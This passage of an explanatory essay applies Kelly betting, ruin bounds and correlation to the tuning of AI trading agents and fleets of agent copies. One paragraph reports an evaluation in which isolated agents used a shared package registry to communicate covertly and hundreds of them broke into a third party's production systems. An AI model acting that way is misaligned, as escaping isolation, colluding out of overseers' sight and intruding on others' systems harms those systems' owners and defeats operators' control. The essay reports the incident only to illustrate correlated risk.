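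A small error in the estimated win rate can therefore cancel the growth from a small edge. On the trade that wins 55% of the time, an agent that believes it wins 60% gets no growth. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) uses a coin that lands heads 52% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 4%. Overestimating the win rate by two percentage points would cancel the growth on this coin. Even after about 625 tosses, the standard error of the estimated win rate, which is the typical size of its sampling error, would still be two points.

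The formula is symmetrical for moderate errors, but an agent that greatly overestimates its edge can lose nearly everything, while a large enough underestimate only makes it stop betting. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, say the Kelly rule's main disadvantage is that it can call for very large bets. An agent that believes it will win 95% of its even-money bets stakes 90% of its bankroll. If it actually wins 75% of them, which is still an excellent edge, its typical bankroll shrinks by about 9% per bet.

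Errors in the estimated edge do harm even when they average out to zero, because the agent stakes the most when it most overestimates its edge. When the typical error is as large as the edge, the average growth rate in Aldous and Bruss's model is only about 24% of what an agent with perfect knowledge would achieve. That figure already assumes the agent doesn't bet when its estimated edge is negative.

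Aldous and Bruss leave out unlikely events with large consequences, for which the squared-error rule doesn't hold. In the gamble that wins 2 or loses 98, the edge disappears if the chance of a loss is 2% instead of 1%. A hundred trades are too few to distinguish the two chances reliably, because even at 2%, about 13% of such records would contain no loss.

### Sixty wins in a hundred

Suppose an agent has won 60 of 100 even-money bets. If its true win rate is 60%, the Kelly stake is 20%. But the standard error of the win rate is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100, or about 4.9 percentage points. A one-sided 95% lower bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the estimate, at about 52%. The Kelly stake for a 52% win rate is only about 4%.

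| Stake | Growth per bet if the true rate is 60% | Growth per bet if the true rate is 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 4% | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Staking 20% risks a steady loss, while staking 4% is safe in both cases but gives up nearly two-thirds of the growth if the estimate is right. More data would narrow the gap between the two stakes. After 600 wins in 1,000 bets, the lower bound would be about 57.5%, which supports a stake of 15%.

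The 95% level is a convention that does not follow from the mathematics of growth. To get the best growth on average, a tuner needs to know how plausible a large edge was before there were any results.

### Fractional Kelly as shrinkage

Gamblers commonly bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly stake. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (Metel, 2017) describes half as a popular choice. The usual reason is to reduce swings in the bankroll, but there is also a statistical reason.

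Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, supposes that a trader draws a strategy from a pool in which the true edges are scattered around zero with standard deviation s. The trader sees only an estimate of the edge, and its error has standard deviation τ. If the trader always stakes a fraction c of the Kelly stake for the raw estimate, betting the other way when the estimate is negative, the average growth rate is approximately

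c × s² − c² × (s² + τ²) ÷ 2

Only the real edges, measured by s², contribute to the first term. The second is the cost of the swings, and it includes τ² because the trader's stakes also respond to noise. The best fraction is

c = s² ÷ (s² + τ²)

If the estimates are perfect, τ is zero and the trader should stake the full Kelly amount. If the errors are as large as the spread of real edges, the best stake is half the Kelly amount. Staking full Kelly on the raw estimate then gives no growth on average, and with larger errors the average growth is negative.

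For the record of 60 wins in 100, τ is about 0.10, because the edge on an even-money bet changes by two points for every point of the win rate. The best stake then depends on s:

| Spread of true edges, s | Best stake after 60 wins in 100 | Best stake after 600 wins in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 18% |
| 0.20 | 16% | 20% |

The tuner has to choose s from knowledge outside the record, such as how similar agents have done. For trading agents, s may be very small. The agents in the fleets that Barton and colleagues studied had no edge in predicting price direction, and in a pool like that, 60 wins in 100 would justify almost no stake.

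A more complicated strategy also needs more data. Li shows that τ² is at least the number of fitted parameters divided by the number of independent observations. A strategy with ten fitted parameters therefore needs about 1,000 observations to be as precise as one with a single parameter and 100 observations. Averaging several versions of a strategy, each fitted to slightly different data, can reduce τ and so justify a larger stake.

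Multiplying the stake by c has the same effect as multiplying the estimated edge by c and then staking the full Kelly amount. Statisticians call this shrinkage, which means pulling a noisy estimate towards a more cautious value, in this case an edge of zero. Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, proved a version of this equivalence for portfolios. They argue that fractional Kelly does well in practice mainly because it reduces estimation error. In their 1,000 simulated trials with portfolios of 25 stocks, an investor who shrank the estimated returns but had to estimate the risks lost far less growth than one who knew the true risks but used raw average returns.

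The cautious value can also come from the market odds. Research notes by Steven Morse show that averaging your own probability with the one the odds imply leads to fractional Kelly. If the odds imply 50%, the agent estimates 60%, and the tuner trusts each equally, the combined estimate is 55%. The stake is then 10% of the bankroll, half the full Kelly stake of 20%.

Evidence from betting supports smaller stakes. *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty* reports that shrinking the stake improved results on new data, in simulations and on tennis bets. In Metel's work on horse races, the method with the highest returns allowed for errors in the estimated probabilities and bet much less than standard Kelly.

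Aldous and Bruss write that in preliminary work they found it difficult to improve on an agent that acts as if its estimate were true. In their model, the benefit of reducing every stake by a fixed fraction depends heavily on the size of the errors. Halving every stake raises average growth from 24% to 60% of the maximum when the typical error equals the edge, but lowers it from 76% to 69% when the typical error is half the edge. Half Kelly is therefore a reasonable guess when the tuner knows little about the errors, but the fraction of the Kelly stake should rise as the record grows.

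Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, argue that the theoretical Kelly stake is often too small. If the assumed distribution includes a very unlikely but enormous loss, the rule can reject a bet that looks excellent in the data. They show that a bettor who sets stakes from sampled results would take such "golden" opportunities. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the enormous loss can happen, and its absence from a sample is weak evidence that it can't. Anyone tuning an agent should have another reason to leave the loss out of the calculation, such as a contract that caps it.

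### Whether uncertainty alone should lower the stake

Participants in the forum discussion *Never Go Full Kelly* disagreed about what justifies the smaller stake. One argued that uncertainty about the probability calls for less than full Kelly, because overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Another replied that a bettor with logarithmic utility who has properly taken the evidence into account should stake full Kelly on the resulting probability, which already reflects the uncertainty.

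The growth formula supports the second participant on the narrow point. For any stake, the growth rate is a straight-line function of p, so only the average value of p matters. If an agent's win rate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%, the stake with the highest expected growth is 20%, exactly as if the rate were known to be 60%. But the win rate in a short record is usually not a good estimate of that average, because it ignores how rare large edges are. The first participant's advice is right for an agent that sets its stakes from raw estimates, as many probably do.

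A tuner should therefore shrink the estimated edge or the stake, but not both. If the agent's forecasting model already pulls its estimates towards zero by the right amount, halving the stake as well makes the agent bet too little to maximize growth. Li points out that this mistake is at least on the safe side.

There can still be other reasons to stake less. An owner may be more risk-averse than a growth-maximiser. Participants in the forum discussion also mentioned that the odds may change suddenly, which would leave even a bettor whose past estimates were accurate relying on a wrong estimate.

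### An experiment with known odds

Knowing the odds exactly doesn't guarantee good betting. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly students of economics or finance and young professionals at finance firms, to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players had half an hour, enough for about 300 tosses, and could bet any part of their money on either side at even money. Payouts were capped at $250, but players learned of the cap only if they came close to it.

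A player who staked a constant 10% to 20% on heads would have had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. Only 21% of the participants reached it, and 28% went broke, which the experimenters defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91, compared with almost $240 for constant staking.

The participants' average bet was 15% of their money, which is slightly below Kelly and would have been a good constant stake. But they kept changing their stakes, which lowers growth. On this coin, a constant stake of 15% gives growth of 0.019 per bet, while alternating between nothing and 30%, which has the same average, gives only 0.007. Eighteen people bet everything on a single toss. Some raised their bets after losses, and two-thirds bet on tails at least once. Those who bet on tails most often were more likely to do so just after a run of heads.

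When the odds are known and the tosses are independent, earlier results are no reason to change the fraction of the bankroll staked, though the dollar amount rises and falls with the bankroll. Results should change the fraction only as far as they improve the estimate of the odds, and these players already knew the odds. Similarly, a tuner who raises or lowers an AI agent's stake after every few trades, without learning much about the agent's edge, adds variation that reduces growth.

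Viswanathan (2016), in *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy*, defends some of the bold players, arguing that someone who counts other wealth as part of the bankroll may rationally stake all the money in the game. This is a fair point about people for whom $25 is a small sum. But a player who loses everything also loses the remaining tosses, which were worth far more than $25. With a maximum payout of $250, someone who stakes everything on the first toss can't average more than $150. Outside wealth also doesn't explain why anyone would bet on tails.

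Haghani and Dewey also simulated players who staked a constant 40%. The growth rate at that stake is negative, but about 70% of the players reached the maximum of ten times their starting money, because the swings are so large and a player can stop on reaching it. An agent that stakes far too much can look successful in the same way if its run ends when it reaches a target. If it kept playing without a cap, its typical bankroll would shrink.

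### What the rule assumes

The Kelly rule assumes that the agent can reinvest its winnings over many bets. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. Each week he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected gain. The rule also gives poor guidance near the end of a short game. In *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, Gwern calculated the bets that maximise the average payout in Haghani and Dewey's game. With $25 and up to three tosses left, the player should bet everything. With ten tosses left the best bet is about $14, and with a hundred it is about $4, slightly less than the Kelly stake of $5.

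The Kelly stake may also be smaller than the smallest order an agent can place. Suppose an agent has $100 and finds the trade that wins 55% of the time, but the minimum order is $50. The Kelly stake is $10, and staking half its bankroll each time would shrink the typical bankroll by about 8.5% per trade. As a rough guide for even-money bets, the agent should decline if the minimum order is more than twice its Kelly stake. An agent whose bankroll has fallen may therefore have to stop while it still has money and an edge.

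The basic formula covers one bet at a time, with odds that stay fixed until the bet is settled. When several bets are open at once, the agent has to choose all the stakes together. Tepelyan and Lam note that a direct calculation must cover every combination of wins and losses, more than a million for twenty bets.

Changing odds can also lead an agent to stake too much. Suppose it finds a bet with a 50% chance of winning that pays 2 to 1, and stakes the Kelly amount of 25%. Before the result is known, the payout on new bets rises to 5 to 1. Applying the same reasoning again, the agent adds 22.5%, for a total of 47.5%, although it would have staked only 40% had the better odds been available from the start. Similarly, a trading agent that buys more each time a price falls can build up a dangerously large position, even though each purchase seemed justified when it was made.

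The formula also takes the odds as known. In a long game with a large edge, a player can learn them along the way and lose little. Gwern found that a player who isn't told the coin's bias, but starts from a sensible guess and updates it after each toss, wins on average only about $1 less than one who knows it. Most trading agents have much smaller edges, and their odds may change before they have learned them.

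Finally, the rule assumes that nothing ends the betting early. At a stake of 20%, four losses in a row take the bankroll from 100 to 41, and an operator who withdraws any agent that has lost half its money would do so at that point. The growth rate doesn't account for the later bets the agent would miss. If a smaller stake makes withdrawal less likely, the agent may end up with more money by staking less than Kelly, even if it knows its edge exactly.

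## Bounding the chance of ruin

An agent should decide how far below the Kelly stake to go based on the chance of ruin at each stake. How that chance is calculated depends on whether the agent stakes a fixed amount or a share of its bankroll. Some events would end its run at any stake, and those need a separate limit.

### Fixed stakes

Suppose an agent bets one unit at a time at even money and wins each bet with probability p, which is above one half. The chance that it ever loses a bankroll of u units is

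((1 − p) ÷ p)^u

To see why, let q be the chance of ever falling one unit below the current level. The agent loses the next bet with probability 1 − p, which takes it there. If it wins instead, with probability p, it must then fall two units, which has a chance of q². So q = (1 − p) + p × q², and the solution below 1 is (1 − p) ÷ p. An agent with u units has to fall by one unit u times to go broke, so its chance of going broke is q^u.

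| Bankroll | Win rate 52% | Win rate 55% | Win rate 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| 10 units | 45% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 20 units | 20% | 1.8% | 0.03% |

If the win rate is 50% or lower, an agent that keeps playing is certain to go broke.

Halving the stake doubles the number of bets the bankroll can cover, which squares the chance of ruin. With a 60% win rate and a bankroll of 100, an agent that bets 20 at a time has a 13% chance of going broke, and one that bets 10 has a 1.7% chance.

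Most of this danger comes early. If the agent that bets 10 at a time doubles its money, it has 20 units and its remaining chance of ruin is 0.03%. If a tuner doubles the stake in response to the gain, the agent is back at 10 units, with a 1.7% chance of ruin.

### The Lundberg bound

Most agents' results vary more than this. Insurers have the same difficulty, because they collect steady premiums but pay claims of very different sizes. In 1903 the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg began the theory that led to a simple bound for an insurer with starting capital u:

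chance of ruin ≤ e^(−Ru)

The number R, called the adjustment coefficient, measures how quickly extra capital reduces the danger. For an agent whose results are independent and all follow the same distribution, R is the positive number that satisfies

average of e^(−R × result) = 1

where gains count as positive results and losses as negative ones. When R is zero, the average is 1. For a favourable gamble, the average dips below 1 as R increases and then climbs back through 1 as the losses begin to dominate. A computer can find the crossing point by trial and error. For the even-money bet, e^(−R) equals (1 − p) ÷ p, so the bound is the same as the gambler's formula.

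The proof uses a martingale, a quantity that neither rises nor falls on average. The quantity is e^(−R × bankroll), which starts at e^(−Ru) and is at least 1 if the bankroll reaches zero or less. If ruin were more likely than e^(−Ru), those cases alone would push the average above its starting value. *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wienner process perturbation* (2021) uses a martingale for an insurer whose income also fluctuates.

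Two gambles with the same expected gain and variance can have different bounds. An agent that repeatedly wins 10 with 55% probability or loses 10 has an R of about 0.020. One that wins 2 with 99% probability or loses 98 has an R of about 0.013. To bring the bound down to 1%, the first agent needs a bankroll of about 230 and the second about 360.

The second agent's bound is also very sensitive to the chance of the large loss. If that chance is 1.5% instead of 1%, the gamble is still favourable, but the bound for a bankroll of 360 rises from 1% to 13%. A tuner who computed R from a record with no losses would find no crossing point and might conclude that ruin was impossible.

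### When one loss can be enormous

The equation for R has a solution only if the average of e^(R × loss) is finite for some positive R. *Ruin probability of a discrete-time risk process with proportional reinsurance and investment* (Jasiulewicz and Kordecki, 2013) compares exponential and Pareto losses. With exponential losses, the chance of a loss above x shrinks exponentially as x grows, and the Lundberg bound works. With Pareto losses, that chance shrinks only as a power of x. Because e^(Rx) grows faster than any power of x, the average is infinite for every positive R, and the adjustment coefficient does not exist.

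Pareto losses have a heavy tail, so a very large total loss almost always comes from a single enormous loss rather than a run of moderate ones. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives the standard approximation for this case. When the starting capital u is large, the chance of ruin is proportional to the area beyond u under the curve that plots the chance of a loss above x against x. If that chance falls as 1 ÷ x², for example, the chance of ruin falls only as 1 ÷ u. Doubling the starting capital would then reduce a 10% chance of ruin to 5%, compared with 1% under the Lundberg bound.

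If an agent can lose only what it stakes, its losses do not have a heavy tail in this strict sense. But Edward Thorp, the mathematician who brought Kelly betting to blackjack, points out that a trader who buys on credit or sells borrowed shares can lose much more than the stake.

Losses that depend on one another also change the calculation. *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue* (2026) models dependent insurance claims over PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. This dependence requires a new equation for R, and the result gives only the rate at which ruin becomes less likely as capital grows, not a firm bound for a given amount of capital. A trading agent's losses also often come in clusters, so a tuner who treats them as independent will overestimate R and think the agent safer than it is.

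### Staking a share of the bankroll

An agent that always stakes the same share of its bankroll bets less after every loss. Unless it stakes everything or borrows, it never quite reaches zero, but it can fall a long way. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives an approximate formula for the chance of ever falling to a fraction x of the starting bankroll. At c times the Kelly stake, for c up to 2, it is

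x^(2/c − 1)

This is the Lundberg bound applied to the logarithm of the bankroll. On a logarithmic scale, a win or a loss moves the agent the same distance whatever its bankroll, so the agent is in effect making fixed bets again. If the steps are tiny, R is twice the average step divided by the variance. Let g be the growth rate at full Kelly. If the agent bets c times the Kelly amount, the average step is (2c − c²) × g and the variance is 2c² × g, so R is 2/c − 1.

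| Stake | Chance of ever falling to a half | To a quarter | To a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter Kelly | 0.8% | 0.006% | 0.00001% |
| Half Kelly | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Full Kelly | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| One and a half times Kelly | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Double Kelly | certain | certain | certain |

Half Kelly gives up a quarter of the growth of full Kelly and cuts the chance that the bankroll ever halves from one in two to one in eight. In Thorp's experience, most gamblers and investors strongly prefer half Kelly for this reason. He also calculates that the bankroll has a two-thirds chance of doubling before it halves at full Kelly, and an eight-ninths chance at half Kelly.

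The tuner can set x to the fraction of the starting account below which the agent could no longer operate. If a $100 account becomes useless below $20, x is 0.2, and the chance of ruin is 20% at full Kelly and 0.8% at half Kelly.

These figures depend on the true Kelly stake, not the estimated one. If an agent stakes half of what the Kelly rule recommends, but its true edge is half of its estimate, it is staking full Kelly. Its chance of losing half its money at some point is then 50%, not 12.5%. If the true edge is a quarter of the estimate, the agent is staking double Kelly and will certainly lose half its money at some point.

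The formula also measures the fall from the starting bankroll, whereas an operator is more likely to watch the drawdown from the latest peak. In the same approximation, an agent at full Kelly has a 50% chance of a 50% drawdown before its bankroll first doubles. At half Kelly the chance is about 26%. Each new peak gives the bankroll another chance to fall by half, so a 50% drawdown is certain to happen eventually at any constant share, though at a small share it may take an extremely long time. An operator who withdraws agents after a 50% drawdown should therefore estimate the chance of one within the planned run.

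Finally, the formula assumes that the agent can adjust its position continuously as prices move. Thorp gives the example of October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of American shares fell 23% in one day. An investor who held shares worth twice their own money would have lost 46% of it before being able to sell. Thorp also calculated a Kelly stake of about 6.2 times the investor's money for shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, but advised against it because prices can jump. At that leverage, a 23% fall would wipe out the investor's money and leave a debt of more than 40% of the original sum.

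### Risk-constrained Kelly

A tuner may prefer to start from an acceptable risk and work back to the stake. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, look for the bets with the highest growth rate for which the chance of ever falling below a fraction α of the starting bankroll is less than β. They found this problem too hard to solve directly in general, so they replaced the limit with a stricter condition that a computer can handle easily. Let the growth factor be the number by which one round of betting multiplies the bankroll. The condition is

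average of (growth factor)^(−λ) ≤ 1, where λ = log β ÷ log α

Any bet that meets this condition also meets the original limit, for a reason similar to the one behind the Lundberg bound. If the starting bankroll is set to 1, the quantity bankroll^(−λ) also starts at 1, and the condition prevents it from rising on average. Whenever the bankroll is below α, this quantity is above 1 ÷ β, so the chance that the bankroll ever falls below α is less than β.

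For an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time, the condition gives these stakes:

| Limit on the risk | λ | Largest stake | Growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of losing half | 1 | 20% | 0.020 |
| 1% chance of losing nine-tenths | 2 | 13.4% | 0.018 |
| 10% chance of losing half | 3.3 | 9.3% | 0.014 |
| 10% chance of losing three-tenths | 6.5 | 5.4% | 0.009 |

The first limit doesn't reduce growth, because the full Kelly stake of 20% already meets it. The last reduces growth by more than half. Each value of λ also limits the chance of falls of every other size. For example, an agent that follows the limit in the last row has at most a 1.1% chance of ever losing half its money.

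For a single bet with two outcomes, the method gives a fractional Kelly stake. When the agent makes several bets at once, the method can do better than fractional Kelly because it can change the mix of bets as well as the total staked. Busseti and colleagues tested it on 19 simultaneous bets, with a limit of 10% on the chance of losing more than 30%. In 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds, full Kelly grew by 0.062 per round but lost more than 30% at some point in about 40% of runs. The constrained bets grew by 0.043 per round and lost that much in 7.3% of runs. When the researchers relaxed λ until the measured risk was almost exactly 10%, growth rose to 0.047, compared with about 0.035 for fractional Kelly at the same risk.

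In a second test, with returns more like those of a share portfolio, fractional Kelly did essentially as well as the constrained bets. Someone tuning an agent that makes one kind of trade therefore gives up little by using the simpler rule, provided they derive the fraction from an explicit limit on losses.

The user has to choose α and β, because the mathematics does not determine them. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021), which applies the method, treats the choice as a matter of preference. The guarantee holds only if the list of possible outcomes and their probabilities is correct. If the list omits a crash, the computed stake gives no protection against one.

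### Events that end the run at any stake

A smaller stake does not help the delivery robot in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. The robot earns 90 points a trip on the short route, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, or 80 points a trip on the safe route. Its chance of surviving n trips on the short route is 0.99^n, which is about 61% after 50 trips and 37% after 100.

If destruction also costs the robot the points for that trip, its expected total over n trips on the short route is

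90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^n) = 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n)

The safe route earns 80 × n points in n trips, which is more than the short route's expected total from the 23rd trip on. The short route's expected total never exceeds 8,910 points, however long the robot is meant to work, and the safe route passes that amount on the 112th trip.

This comparison counts trips, but the short route takes 10 time steps and the safe one takes 20. If the robot can start a new delivery as soon as it finishes the last, it makes twice as many trips on the short route in the same time. The short route then has the higher expected total for up to about 1,900 time steps, or 190 short trips, and a robot has only a 15% chance of surviving that many. Maximising the expected total over a long horizon does not guarantee a low chance of ruin, so a tuner who wants the robot to survive must make survival a separate requirement.

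Tuning from results would probably also favour the short route. After 50 trips, six in ten robots on that route would have a perfect record and 4,500 points each, compared with 4,000 for a robot on the safe route.

The danger may also differ between deployments. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* gives the example of the robot working in either a small town or a big city, and argues that a policy optimised for the average of the two may suit neither. If the risk per trip were 0.1% in the town and 1.9% in the city, the average would be 1%, but the chance of surviving 100 trips would be 90% in the town and 15% in the city.

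To set a limit, the tuner can start from the survival chance the whole run requires. If each decision carries the same independent risk, that risk can be at most

1 − (required survival)^(1 ÷ number of decisions)

For a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 decisions, the risk of ruin per decision can be at most about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. A risk of 0.1% per decision leaves only a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000. For 10,000 decisions, the limit drops to about 0.0005%. No ordinary test record is long enough to confirm a risk this low, so the tuner usually needs other evidence, such as a technical control that makes the fatal action impossible.

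When decisions carry different risks, the tuner can treat the permitted risk as a budget. Small risks roughly add up, so a single action with a 1% chance of ending the deployment uses about a fifth of a 5% budget. The budget has to cover the whole planned run. A tuner who grants a new 5% budget every month because the agent survived the previous month accepts a 46% chance of losing the agent within a year.

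Lowering the stake can even increase this kind of risk if the agent is working towards a target, because it needs more bets to get there. With a 60% win rate, an agent typically needs about 34 bets to double its money at the full Kelly stake and about 46 at half Kelly. If every bet also carries a 1% chance that the operator or a regulator shuts the agent down, it has a 71% chance of lasting 34 bets and a 63% chance of lasting 46. Half Kelly is still much safer against trading losses.

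### Changing the stake after computing the bound

These calculations for money losses all assume a constant stake or share of the bankroll, but the tuner's job is to change it. Suppose an agent starts with 100, stakes 10 on each even-money bet, and wins 60% of its bets. Its chance of ruin is 1.7%. Now suppose the tuner raises the stake to a tenth of the bankroll at every new high but doesn't lower it after losses.

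At each new high, the agent again has ten units and about a 0.6% chance of losing everything before it reaches the next high. It faces that chance at every high, so in the long run ruin is certain. About half of such agents would go broke within 600 bets, even with the same edge and first stake as the agent whose chance of ruin was 1.7%. If the tuner also lowered the stake after losses, to keep it at a tenth of the current bankroll, the agent would be staking half Kelly and would never reach zero.

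The risk-constrained Kelly bound can hold even when the stake changes from bet to bet, because its proof only requires each bet to meet the condition. For a favourable bet, any stake below the largest permitted one also meets it. On the 60% bet, the tuner could therefore move the stake between zero and 9.3% in response to any results, and the chance of ever losing half the starting bankroll would stay below 10%.

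The guarantee no longer holds if the tuner raises the ceiling after a good run, or if the agent's edge shrinks while the ceiling stays the same. If the win rate drops from 60% to 55%, an agent staking 9.3% is close to full Kelly, and its chance of losing half its money rises from 10% to about 45%.

Changing the agent's prompt or weights may alter its edge as well as its stakes, and may make it more likely to take an action that gets it shut down. The tuner therefore has to justify both the bound on trading losses and the limit on fatal actions again for each new version. If the prompt changes every hundred decisions, each prompt has a record of only a hundred decisions, which is far too few to support a limit of 0.005%.

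## Allowing for copies that fail together

An operator who runs many copies of an agent can sometimes rely on the ensemble average, because the lucky copies' gains can pay for the unlucky copies' losses. This only works if the operator moves money between the copies and the copies don't all lose at the same time.

### Sharing the bankroll

In the coin game at full stake, the mean bankroll rises by 5% per toss while the typical one shrinks. Suppose that two agents each toss their own coin and then divide their combined money equally before the next round. They both win a quarter of the time, which raises the fund by 50%. Half the time only one wins, and the fund grows by 5%. In the remaining quarter both lose, and it falls by 40%. The growth rate is

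0.25 × log 1.5 + 0.5 × log 1.05 + 0.25 × log 0.6 ≈ −0.002

A single agent has a growth rate of −0.053, so sharing with one partner removes nearly all of the decline. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, give the formula for any number of agents. If k out of N agents win, the fund grows by the factor

1.5 × k ÷ N + 0.6 × (N − k) ÷ N

and the growth rate is the average logarithm of this factor over all possible values of k.

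| Agents sharing | Growth rate per round | What 100 becomes after 100 rounds at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.053 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.002 | 82 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 480 |
| 10 | 0.039 | about 5,100 |
| No limit | 0.049 | about 13,150 |

Three agents are enough to make the game profitable over time, and a very large group gets the full ensemble average.

Sharing a fund has much the same effect as staking less. If two agents take turns instead of tossing together, each toss risks half of the common fund, and the growth rate is exactly zero, as it is for a lone agent that stakes half its money. Four agents taking turns risk a quarter of the fund on each toss, which is the Kelly stake for this game. A lone agent could stake a quarter of its money too, but it would make only one toss per round while the group makes four.

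Sharing can also delay ruin. Yaari and Solomon simulated a game in which each player triples their money or loses all of it with equal probability. A player's expected money rises by 50% per round, but all of the billion simulated players who played separately were broke after 32 rounds. Twenty players who share their money go broke only if all twenty lose in the same round, which happens about once in a million rounds.

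Without sharing, a large number of agents helps only for a short time. *The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* gives a long-run approximation (2018) for the average bankroll of N separate agents after t rounds:

growth rate of the average ≈ time-average growth rate − log N ÷ t + σ × √(2 × log N ÷ t)

Here σ is the volatility per round, about 0.46 in the coin game. Both corrections shrink to zero as t grows, so the average eventually grows at the same rate as a single agent. A thousand separate agents keep up with the ensemble average for roughly 70 rounds. Doubling the period requires squaring the number of agents, so it takes a million to keep up for roughly 140 rounds.

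An operator who owns all the accounts can share money between them after every round, but a brokerage whose customers each have their own account cannot. If the brokerage charges a percentage of all the money it manages, its income follows the average account, which a few lucky customers can keep high for a while after the typical customer has lost most of their money.

### When the losses come together

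If all the agents bet on the same coin, they win and lose together. The fund then grows by 50% or falls by 40% no matter how many agents share it, and the growth rate stays at −0.053.

Most groups of agents are somewhere between these extremes. Peters and Adamou (2015), in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, work out the growth rate when every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent results and 1 for identical ones. With expected growth μ and volatility σ, N agents that share equally grow at

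μ − (σ² ÷ 2) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

As N increases, this approaches μ − ρσ² ÷ 2, so correlation limits how much adding agents can help. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, expresses the same limit as an effective sample size of 1 ÷ ρ. If the correlation is 0.1, a thousand copies reduce the swings no more than ten independent agents would.

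Suppose all agents in the coin game share one coin in some rounds and toss their own coins in the rest. Three agents break even if they share a coin in about 23% of rounds. If the agents share a coin in more than about 48% of rounds, they can't make the fund grow, however many there are.

A common shock is an event that hits every copy of an agent at once, such as a market crash, a faulty update to the underlying model or a change in a platform's rules. A shared mistaken belief can have the same effect. If every copy believes it wins 60% of its even-money bets but wins only 45%, adding copies will not give the fund an edge.

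Copies in separate environments may also find ways to influence each other. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. The agents found that they could all reach an internal package registry, and they used it as a message board. About 700 of them then took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An operator who treated the agents' risks as independent would have greatly underestimated the chance that so many would break the rules together.

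### Copies that face the same test

An operator may also keep or drop whole copies based on their results. Brennan and colleagues model this with a lineage, a population of copies that all follow the same policy. In each generation, the following happens:

1. Every copy faces the same choice between a task action, which completes the assigned task, and a conduct action, which follows a rule.
2. A share f of the copies takes the task action, and the rest take the conduct action.
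3. The environment rewards one of the two actions, and it rewards the same one for every copy. It rewards the task action with probability p.
4. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies for the next generation. The others produce none.

The lineage therefore grows by the factor m × f when the environment rewards the task and by m × (1 − f) when it rewards conduct. Its growth rate is

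log m + p × log f + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Suppose that p is 80% and that each successful copy produces two new ones.

| Share taking the task action | Chance that a given copy earns the reward | Growth rate of the lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.193 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.148 |
| 99% | 79.4% | −0.236 |
| 100% | 80% | minus infinity |

A copy has the best chance of a reward if it always takes the task action. But if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct, after five generations on average. The growth rate is highest where p ÷ f = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = p. The lineage should therefore split its copies 80/20, even though each copy then earns the reward only 68% of the time.

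The best split depends on how often the copies share the same state. If each copy's reward depended on a different customer's independent judgment, about 80% of the copies would succeed in every generation by taking the task action, and there would be no reason to split them. Brennan and colleagues also calculate that the best share for the task action is 0.88 when the copies share a state half the time, and 0.97 when they share one a tenth of the time. Even at a tenth, a lineage that put every copy on the task would die out after 50 generations on average.

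The split helps the lineage but hurts individual copies. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) compares a similar model to a choice between two ferries, one well maintained and one leaking. Every sensible passenger boards the well-maintained ferry, so if it sinks, the only survivors are people who chose badly. In a second version of the model, fund managers each diversify by holding the whole market, so one crash closes all their funds.

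Diversifying this way can be unfair to an operator's customers. If the operator permanently assigns a fifth of the copies to the conduct action, the customers who depend on those copies get a successful result only 20% of the time. Rotating the assignment would give every customer a 68% chance, which is still less than the 80% each could have had. The operator should probably diversify this way only if the customers have agreed to it or would also be hurt by losing the whole fleet.

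### The link to Kelly betting

The lineage faces the same problem as a gambler who must divide a bankroll between two horses. If the winning horse pays m for each unit bet on it, putting a share f on the first horse multiplies the bankroll by m × f if that horse wins and by m × (1 − f) if the other does. The best share to put on each horse is again its probability of winning, whatever m is.

With m = 2, the gambler puts 80% on one horse and 20% on the other, and ends the race with 1.6 or 0.4 times the starting bankroll. Staking 60% on an even-money bet and keeping the rest in cash would give the same results, and 60% is the Kelly stake for an 80% chance of winning. The copies on the less popular action therefore serve the same purpose as the cash a Kelly bettor holds back.

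The growth lost by choosing a share other than p is

p × log(p ÷ f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − f))

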